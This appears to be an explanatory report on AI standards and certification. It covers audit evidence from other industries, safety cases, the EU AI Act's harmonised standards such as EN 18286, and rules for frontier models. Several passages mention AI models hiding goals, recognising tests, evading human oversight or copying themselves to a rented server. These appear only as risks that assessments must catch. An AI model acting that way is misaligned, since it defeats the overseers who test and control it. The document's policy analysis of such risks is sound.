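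A customer who takes a safety certificate as a sign of low risk can be badly misled. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, examined a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms. Certified firms reported somewhat fewer minor accidents per 1,000 employees than other firms (54 against 62), but far more deaths (0.59 against 0.05). Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant. Certification almost certainly did not cause the difference, since firms in dangerous industries were more likely to seek certification.

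Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also describe research on firms that adopt a standard for the sake of their image and change little in practice. Among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard thoroughly performed better environmentally than uncertified facilities, but those that implemented it poorly did not. Certified facilities as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones, a less favourable result than Potoski and Prakash's. Because thorough and careless facilities hold the same certificate, a customer cannot use it to tell them apart.

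Researchers could make these comparisons because injury and pollution figures exist for both certified and uncertified workplaces. Nobody has comparable figures on how often models deceive their users. A study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes models more honest would therefore have to measure honesty first, which regulating the process was meant to avoid.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

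Coglianese and Lazer argued that private auditors probably have a reason to be lenient, because they want to satisfy their clients. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must hire auditors, who measure emissions on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

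The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues put about half, chosen at random, under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

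Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but when the colleges measured the same plants, 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants just below the limit (at 75 to 100 per cent of it), but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent across all pollutants. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not fully explain the improvement.

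The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment could not show how much each one contributed. Plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because in the year before the experiment Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. For AI, the repeat readings would be the hardest part to copy. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions with its own instrument, but it has no instrument for detecting an AI system's hidden goals. It could only check again whether the developer had a risk assessment and followed it. But random assignment and central payment require no measurement, so a regulator could introduce both for AI audits without waiting for better tests.

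Even an honest auditor can miss a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, the independent organisation that assesses certain products under EU law. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that a notified body had to examine the implant's design and then check that the manufacturer kept to its approved quality system. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* reported that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP's implants.

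Lawyers for victims and distributors complained that TÜV had never checked the implants themselves, although it could have arrived unannounced or tested samples. TÜV's lawyers replied that its task was only to inspect the manufacturing process (Medical Xpress, 2013). The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

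The court left liability to national courts, which apply different rules, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) pointed out. A French court ordered TÜV to compensate the victims, but an appeal court overturned the order. German courts dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). An auditor could therefore fulfil its legal duties while the manufacturer filled implants with the wrong material. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit such manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

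An AI developer could similarly submit one model for assessment and sell another. This would be easier to detect than the wrong silicone, because a program can compute a short fingerprint from a model's files that changes if anybody alters them. An auditor could arrive unannounced and compare the assessed model's fingerprint with that of the model on the company's servers. A committee could write this as a verifiable requirement today. It would catch PIP's type of fraud, but it would not show whether the assessed model was safe.

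### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer writes it, and an independent assessor looks for weaknesses. British regulators have long required safety cases for hazardous installations such as offshore oil platforms.

For the refund agent, the main claim might be that wrongful refunds will cost the shop no more than €500 a month. The developer would support this with narrower claims that the payment program enforces the refund rule, that the warehouse opens every parcel before it confirms a return, and that a supervisor can stop the agent within two seconds. The evidence would include a computer-checked proof, warehouse records and timed trials. If the developer had to meet only separate requirements for the payment program and the stop instruction, an assessor might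 not ask whether the warehouse opens the parcels. In a safety case, the assessor can see that the main claim depends on it.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles and similar products that operate without human supervision. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes for the developer to consider. It also requires an independent assessment, as well as measurements after release to check whether the safety case's claims still hold. But it sets no maximum crash rate and leaves each manufacturer to justify its own level of risk.

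Holtman's argument about disagreeing experts depends on a broad duty to demonstrate safety, which a safety case would supply. Even without a test for hidden goals, a committee could require every safety case to address them, and a developer with no evidence about them would have a visible gap in its argument.

| Part of the safety case | What a standard could fix | What assessors would still have to judge |
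|---|---|---|
| Main claim | It must name the system, its use and the greatest harm the developer would accept | Whether society should accept that harm |
| Hazards | A list that every developer must address, including hidden goals and recognition of tests | Whether the list has missed something |
| Evidence | The methods, sample sizes and records behind each claim | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
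| Objections | A record of known weaknesses and the developer's replies | Whether the replies are convincing |
| Assessor | Qualifications, independence and access to the model | Whether the assessor searched hard enough |
| Updates | Changes after which the developer must revise the case | Whether other changes affect the argument |

An assessor can verify nearly everything in the middle column. The right-hand column contains most of what matters for safety, and two competent assessors might well disagree about it. Both could also underestimate how doubts add up. If the main claim depends on five independent claims and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, she should be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true. Few assessors could honestly be 95 per cent sure of even one of the claims needed to show that a frontier model has no hidden goals.

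A developer's confidence can also weaken a safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. An AI developer whose earlier models had caused no serious harm could easily make the same assumption about its next one.

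## How European law gives AI standards legal force

A regulator can ignore a certificate or a safety case unless a law gives it weight. The European Union has given standards such weight since 1985, when it began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. For example, a law might say that toys must not choke small children, while a standard specifies how hard a tester should pull on a teddy bear's eyes. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies the same system to AI.

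The standards now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, for example in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The shop's refund agent almost certainly falls into neither group. General-purpose models have separate duties, and for now they have a code of practice instead of standards. Following the code gives no presumption of conformity. A better example here is a company that sells employers a program for ranking job applicants.

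### From the Act to the Official Journal

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the essential requirements for high-risk systems, and later articles add duties for the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written policies and procedures covering matters such as testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. The article does not specify how detailed these documents must be, and a harmonised standard should set the level of detail that is enough.

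The Commission starts the process by asking the European standards bodies for a standard. It sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. It replaced that request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, formed in June 2021, drafts the standards. The Commission says seven of its officials follow the work as observers. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they cannot vote and do not write the text.

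EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first standard to have gone through the whole process.

| Step | Who acts | What happened with EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | Parliament and Council | Article 17 of the AI Act |
| Request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | Draft dated October 2025 |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies vote, and anyone may comment | Opened on 30 October 2025 |
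| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption and publication | CEN and CENELEC | Adopted on 12 July 2026, published by 30 July |
| Review and citation | Commission | In effect from 14 October 2026 |

The opening date of the enquiry comes from Longterm Wiki. Sources give different dates for the summer of 2026 because they recorded different steps. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from June, lists the vote as closed on 11 June and gives 4 August as the planned publication date. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, probably the day when CEN and CENELEC ratified the result of the vote. The standard came out slightly earlier than planned, as CEN-CENELEC's announcement of 30 July, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, describes it as already published.

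The standard did not yet have legal effect when the announcement declared that "This standard changes everything." A harmonised standard gains legal effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission did so with Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and EN 18286 began to give a presumption of conformity on 14 October 2026. A company that adopted the standard in August did the same work as one that adopted it in November, but had no presumption of conformity for about the first two months.

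Even after a standard has been cited, Parliament or a member state can object that it does not fully satisfy the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What the presumption covers

Every harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. In EN 18286, Annex ZA lists Article 17(1), which requires a quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep that documentation up to date. The presumption of conformity covers only these two provisions.

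Suppose a national authority investigates the company that sells the ranking program. If the company follows EN 18286, the authority must presume that its quality management is adequate unless it finds evidence otherwise. A competitor that designed its own procedures would have to explain why they satisfy Article 17. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so most companies will prefer to follow the standard.

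Suppose the program ranks women below equally qualified men. The relevant rules are Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy, and EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity with either. The company could have faultless procedures and still be selling an unlawful product. The biased ranking might also be evidence that the procedures are inadequate, since a working quality management system should have caught it.

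The public draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. A provider therefore needs procedures for meeting the accuracy requirement, among others, although neither the Act nor EN 18286 sets how accurate the system has to be. The draft's clauses cover design, verification and validation, changes to AI systems, and monitoring after release. They require a good deal of the provider, but like those in ISO/IEC 42001, they concern the organisation and not the behaviour of its product. The procedures for consulting people about risks to their fundamental rights are in an "informative" annex, so a provider may skip them.

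The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and concluded that it was unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in its concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO's management system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, including on the organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A developer that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of the paperwork, and the draft of EN 18286 has an annex showing which clauses correspond, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give one either, because a European standard counts as harmonised only if the Commission requested it, and has legal effect only if the Commission cites it.

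Usually nobody outside the company checks conformity before the product goes on sale. For most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards covering the essential requirements. Otherwise, including while those standards are missing, they must hire a notified body. Harmonised standards therefore make outside assessment less common, which is reasonable only if the standards are precise enough that two providers would read the same clause the same way.

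### The standards still to come

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, shows that all the other main standards supporting the Act were still in development as of July 2026. The table lists them beside the Act's own wording, because a standard can only make precise what the law requires.

| Subject | Draft in July 2026 | What the AI Act asks for | Does the Act fix a figure? |
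|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable" | No; the provider sets test thresholds in advance |
| Data (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | Data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" | No |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | Measures to detect, prevent and reduce harmful bias | No |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Automatic records of events | Providers keep logs for at least six months |
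| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Output that users can interpret, with instructions | No |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | People can monitor, override and stop the system | Normally two people confirm a remote biometric match |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | An "appropriate level" | No |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | An "appropriate level" and resistance to attack | No |

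JTC 21 has evidently rearranged its drafts. In January 2026, prEN 18229-2 was the draft on accuracy and robustness. In the July list of the committee's major projects, that number belongs to transparency, and no general document on accuracy and robustness appears.

Several of the Act's phrases, such as "sufficiently representative" data, would be too imprecise for ISO and IEC drafting rules. The standards are meant to supply the precision that the law lacks, but the new ones seem likely to pass much of that task on to the provider. EN 18286 requires procedures for testing but lets the provider decide what results are acceptable, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected much the same of the draft standard on accuracy. Article 9 also points in this direction, since it requires providers to test against thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

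The Commission could in principle refuse such standards. It reviews standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and several criteria come close to demanding verifiable requirements. A standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and show in an objectively verifiable way that a product meets the law. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources.

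It is hard to predict how strictly the Commission will apply the checklist. EN 18286 fits the last criterion poorly, because a quality management standard has to place requirements on the company. The Commission cited it anyway, which was reasonable because Article 17 also places requirements on the company. The standard on accuracy will be a better test of how strict the Commission is. If that standard lets each provider choose its own pass mark, a strict reviewer could call the choice arbitrary, while a lenient one could reply that the provider has to justify and document it and that the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy.

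Of these drafts, the one on human oversight could be the most useful for alignment. Article 14 already mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. JTC 21 could turn this into a clause with a time limit and a test method, like the two-second clause for the refund agent, and once cited, that clause would have legal effect throughout the EU. No comparable article covers honesty or hidden goals. If researchers found a reliable test for hidden goals, the committee could include it only indirectly, most plausibly through Article 9, by treating a hidden goal as a foreseeable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

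### Late drafts and short cuts

The Commission's first request gave JTC 21 until April 2025 to deliver the standards, but the first of them came out about 15 months late. The committee had started work before the Act was final, and could not simply adopt the international standard on management systems. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

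In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before enquiry. A standard with a positive enquiry result would skip the formal vote.

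Small drafting groups write faster, but a working group that first sees a nearly finished draft has little chance to reopen its main choices. The organisations with the fewest experts are also the least likely to have one in the drafting group. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary and pointed out that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

That defence is weaker than it looks. When a standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts work on immediately after publication, but the Commission would review and cite the first version. A stakeholder who correctly objected during the enquiry that a clause on bias left out disabled applicants could therefore still see the clause acquire legal force unchanged. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission named the enquiry as the point at which any stakeholder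 can review and comment on a draft. EN 18286 apparently did not skip the formal vote, since the catalogue records one. The objection matters more for the delayed drafts, which include the harder subjects.

If the standards committee cannot deliver, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and that it might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. The threat is useful even if the Commission never carries it out, because companies on the committee cannot assume that blocking a strict draft will leave them with no rule.

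In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, up to a final deadline. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that nobody expected the package to affect JTC 21's work much. But the link would have given companies that wanted more time an incentive to prolong arguments over the drafts.

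Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Its recitals, which give the reasons for a law, cite the late standards and the member states' delay in setting up authorities to enforce the Act. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

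Following EN 18286 therefore gives companies a presumption of conformity with duties that do not yet bind anyone. They have more than a year to implement the standard, which is probably about as long as a large company needs. The regulation also lets all small and medium-sized enterprises, not just the smallest, meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, so many may never use the full standard.

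The postponement can exempt some products even after the new deadline. If the company sells the first copy of its ranking program to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after December without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption suits lifts better than AI products, which their makers may update every few weeks, but it still rewards companies for releasing a product before the deadline and then not changing it significantly.

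Machinery now follows a different route. A factory press that uses AI to recognise a worker's hand falls mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for those requirements exist, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards. For other products, the regulation's recitals say that the Commission should request further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the product laws. These must build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited, so any further delay in JTC 21 will delay them too.

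### Who decides what goes into them

Engineers can decide how hard to pull on a teddy bear's eyes in a safety test, but how much bias to tolerate in a hiring program is partly a political question. When Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025, her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights.

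Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had brought the complaint. It had reported in early 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests. The group argued that rules with legal effect should meet the same standards of openness as other EU law.

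The Commission answered that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industrial expertise, and that companies are the main users of the results. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Both majorities could be correct if, for example, one tally counts a self-employed consultant with corporate clients as a consultancy and the other as an independent. The questionnaire would also have missed any experts who did not answer. Outsiders cannot determine which figure is better, because the member list on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, which is a good reason to publish the affiliations.

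In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told the Observatory that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the member list and the minutes, but that anyone who wanted to see them could ask to join the committee through a national standards body. The Commission later added that its digital department neither received the minutes directly nor held documents showing the affiliations. However, five officials from its AI Office can log in to the folders on the platform where JTC 21 stores its minutes.

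The EU pays four civil society organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year to work on standards of every kind. They represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. But the Commission acknowledged that the cost and length of the process still hold such organisations back. Their funding has to cover toys, lifts and machines as well as AI, so it pays for few people who can spend years in drafting meetings.

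The legal side of the dispute depends on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about defective stone beneath a building in Dublin, the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Standards bodies normally sell these documents. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them. The Commission reads the ruling as requiring it to disclose standards that form part of EU law. EN 18286 has been one of these standards since October 2026, so the company's job applicants should be able to obtain the text without buying it.

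The Commission and the Observatory drew opposite conclusions from the 2024 judgment about documents produced before a standard is cited. The Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, so the ruling creates no public interest in releasing them, and that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman pointed out that the court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Her reading seems right. The judgment does not oblige the Commission to release drafting documents, but it does not prevent another court from finding a separate public interest in them.

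Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open, and she added several suggestions, which she cannot force it to follow. Her finding concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced.

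In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (October 2026) welcomed a Commission proposal to replace the regulation that governs European standardisation. Parliament and the Council may be able to use the proposal to require standards bodies to publish the affiliations of everyone who drafts a harmonised standard. This rule would impose little burden, but it would come too late for most of the first set of AI standards.

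## Who writes the rules for frontier models

The AI Act's standards on accuracy and oversight are for systems with a declared use, such as ranking job applicants. A frontier model has no single use, and its developer usually knows far more about it than any standards committee does. Rules for these developers therefore come mostly from the companies themselves, the experts who drafted an EU code of practice, California's legislature and an agreement with the White House. Researchers disagree about how much of this work standards bodies should take over.

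### The case for staying behind the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for rival organisations or use standards in government and business. Their test case was fairness in language models. They argue that consensus is slow, the values are contested, companies have little reason to adopt the resulting standards, and some leading developers do not take part.

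ISO projects take 18 to 36 months, which is slow for models that change constantly. Efforts to include more people slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that others had nearly settled. Standards writers also have fewer measures to agree on. An assessor of a hiring program can compare the shares of men and women it selects for interview, but a language model can write about any group in any setting, and researchers have no comparable figure for that.

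Formal standards can be slow to write. ISO/IEC 42001 took just over three years, whereas the safety chapter of the EU code took about nine months, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Unlike an ISO committee, the chairs did not need about forty national bodies to agree. But even a fast committee needs established practices to write down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

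Roberts and Ziosi point out that standards committees settle disputes on technical grounds, which is a poor way to settle questions of fairness. Under a US rule of thumb, an employer that interviews 50 per cent of male applicants should interview at least 40 per cent of female applicants, which is four-fifths of the men's rate. One interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the UK.

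But fairness is close to the worst case for a standards body, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present it as typical. Governments with very different equality laws could all accept that an agent must stop within two seconds of being told to. Agreement becomes difficult again when they have to set an acceptable level of risk. A model that helps vaccine researchers might also help a terrorist, and no measurement can settle how much of that risk the research is worth. The premise is therefore a strong objection to international pass marks but a much weaker one to international test methods.

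Frontier models hardly need to work with one another, so their developers have less reason to adopt shared standards than makers of fire hoses do. Some organizations, including Anthropic, have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees considered it an exception. Industry groups and government institutes publish documents on much the same subjects, and people felt overwhelmed by the choice. A model's certificate may also lose its value as soon as the developer updates the model. In some industries a dominant buyer forces its suppliers to get certified, but model developers sell across industries, so few customers have that power.

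Companies' weak incentives to follow safety standards are a good argument for legislation, but they don't settle who should write the standards, because a test method from an industry group is just as voluntary as one from ISO. Roberts and Ziosi accept much of this. Newer organisations displaced ISO in setting the internet's protocols, but companies already had reason to adopt those because they needed their products to be compatible. Companies need outside pressure to adopt safety standards, and governments already know how to use ISO's documents to apply it.

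Some large technology companies are very active in standards bodies and place experts in several national committees at once, which multiplies their influence where each country has one vote. One interviewee contrasted well-paid corporate delegates who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. They had no tradition of taking part, and another interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. But their absence is a choice they can quickly reverse, and some have begun taking part in the United States.

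Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, mainly through management and process standards. More agile partners, including government safety institutes and the industry benchmarking group MLCommons, would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems. Roberts and Ziosi reject the alternative of speeding up ISO because it would weaken the consensus procedures and still leave ISO slower than its rivals.

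Suppose an ISO standard required developers to test whether each new model can break into computer networks, using the latest method from a group of safety institutes. The institutes could replace the test every three months without a revision of the standard. But they would also largely decide how strict the standard was, and no national standards body would vote on their test. In 2025 the links between standards bodies and safety institutes were weak, so they had hardly begun to work out who would be accountable for such a test.

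### The case for formal standards now

Cihon was much more hopeful about standards bodies in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). They had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and treaties, procurement rules and national laws could spread AI safety practices in the same way. Standards could also help rival laboratories trust one another, because a laboratory that publicly commits to a standard gives competitors some information about its precautions without revealing how its model works. Cihon expected the committees to become more contentious over time, so he urged researchers to join early. He found the leading AI laboratories that worried about these risks "conspicuously absent", and Roberts and Ziosi found much the same six years later.

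Cihon did not expect market forces to make companies adopt standards for basic research, because that research is too far from any customer. He also suggested that researchers develop some standards independently and later transfer them to an international body, which is close to Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour. A few years later he added that standards have difficulty influencing the most advanced developers. They mostly raise the minimum by spreading good practice from the leaders to everyone else, which he saw as an obvious challenge for alignment. If the leaders are the first to build a model that can hide its goals, they will face the problem before any standard describes it. Raising the minimum is still useful, because a careless follower with the same capabilities could do just as much damage.

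*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that government safety institutes help write standards for frontier models in three groups of countries, each suited to different subjects.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed a declaration in Seoul in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
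| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All the countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Letting the Seoul signatories set the thresholds makes sense if they have similar attitudes to risk, but other countries would have little reason to accept the result. The last row is odd because a large, slow group with little expertise seems a poor place to start work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2024 NIST, the American government's institute for measurement and standards, thought interpretability needed more basic research before anyone could standardise it.

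*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would have government bodies set the rules without a consensus process. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish hazard levels for AI, and the safeguards each level requires, within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners would verify the safeguards. The proposal is partly based on biosafety levels. A laboratory can look up the level for a known virus, but someone has to measure how dangerous a new AI model is before assigning it a level. The agencies could probably do that for weapons, which they understand well, but they would lack tests for loss of control, as any committee would.

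### The EU's code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, comes closest to a standard for frontier models. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The code offers developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act, but the Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

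According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias among the listed propensities. The chapter lists the ability to evade human oversight separately, as a capability. It names misalignment as a possible source of risk that developers must examine, but sets no limit on how often a model may act against its users' intentions.

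Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can work alone for days. The developer would first describe how people could lose control of the model, for example if it copied itself to a rented server. It would then test whether the model can carry out each step and whether it tends to try. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the developer must eventually estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, and use what it learns after release to correct the analysis.

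Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of similar alignment because two models could score the same on every benchmark even if only one had learned to recognise tests.

*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) expects developers to use at least the state of the art in most cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is a good way to keep the rules current, because the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone revising the text. But no recognised body decides what the state of the art is, so assessors would have to infer it from recent research, much of it by the developers themselves, and might reach different conclusions.

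The drafters also decided against numerical indicators. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says stakeholders should not expect any in the final version and strengthens the reporting duties instead. The developer must repeat its assessment and add safeguards until every identified risk is acceptable, but it writes its own criteria for "acceptable". ISO/IEC 42001 also lets the organisation set its own criteria, but under the code the developer must justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge them. To make the task easier, METR wrote a sample document for a hypothetical developer, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), with example wording and placeholders to fill in.

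The Commission has since helped to clarify some organisational duties by publishing *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company. A developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. An assessor could compare the publication's detailed checklist with a company's organisation chart, but could not yet use a comparable checklist to determine whether a model is misaligned.

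Formal standards for these models will come much later. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission was delaying them to test the code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Roberts and Ziosi recommend this order, with practice first and standards afterwards. This is sensible while the tests are immature, and JTC 21's delays with simpler subjects suggest that starting earlier might not have produced much.

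### An American standard in preparation

In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, invited people to help write a standard for frontier models, INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard concerns the most advanced general-purpose systems and their risks to public safety and security, such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. It will cover all of risk management, from finding a risk to dealing with it.

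The invitation was open to industry, government, academia and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has a prominent role. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to chair a session on it at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

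The Forum's support weakens Roberts and Ziosi's premise that developers are absent, at least in the United States. It also creates the risk that developers will have too much influence, since the companies that would have to follow the standard can devote far more time to drafting it than anybody else. Even with an open invitation, a charity whose only expert has five hours a week can contribute little.

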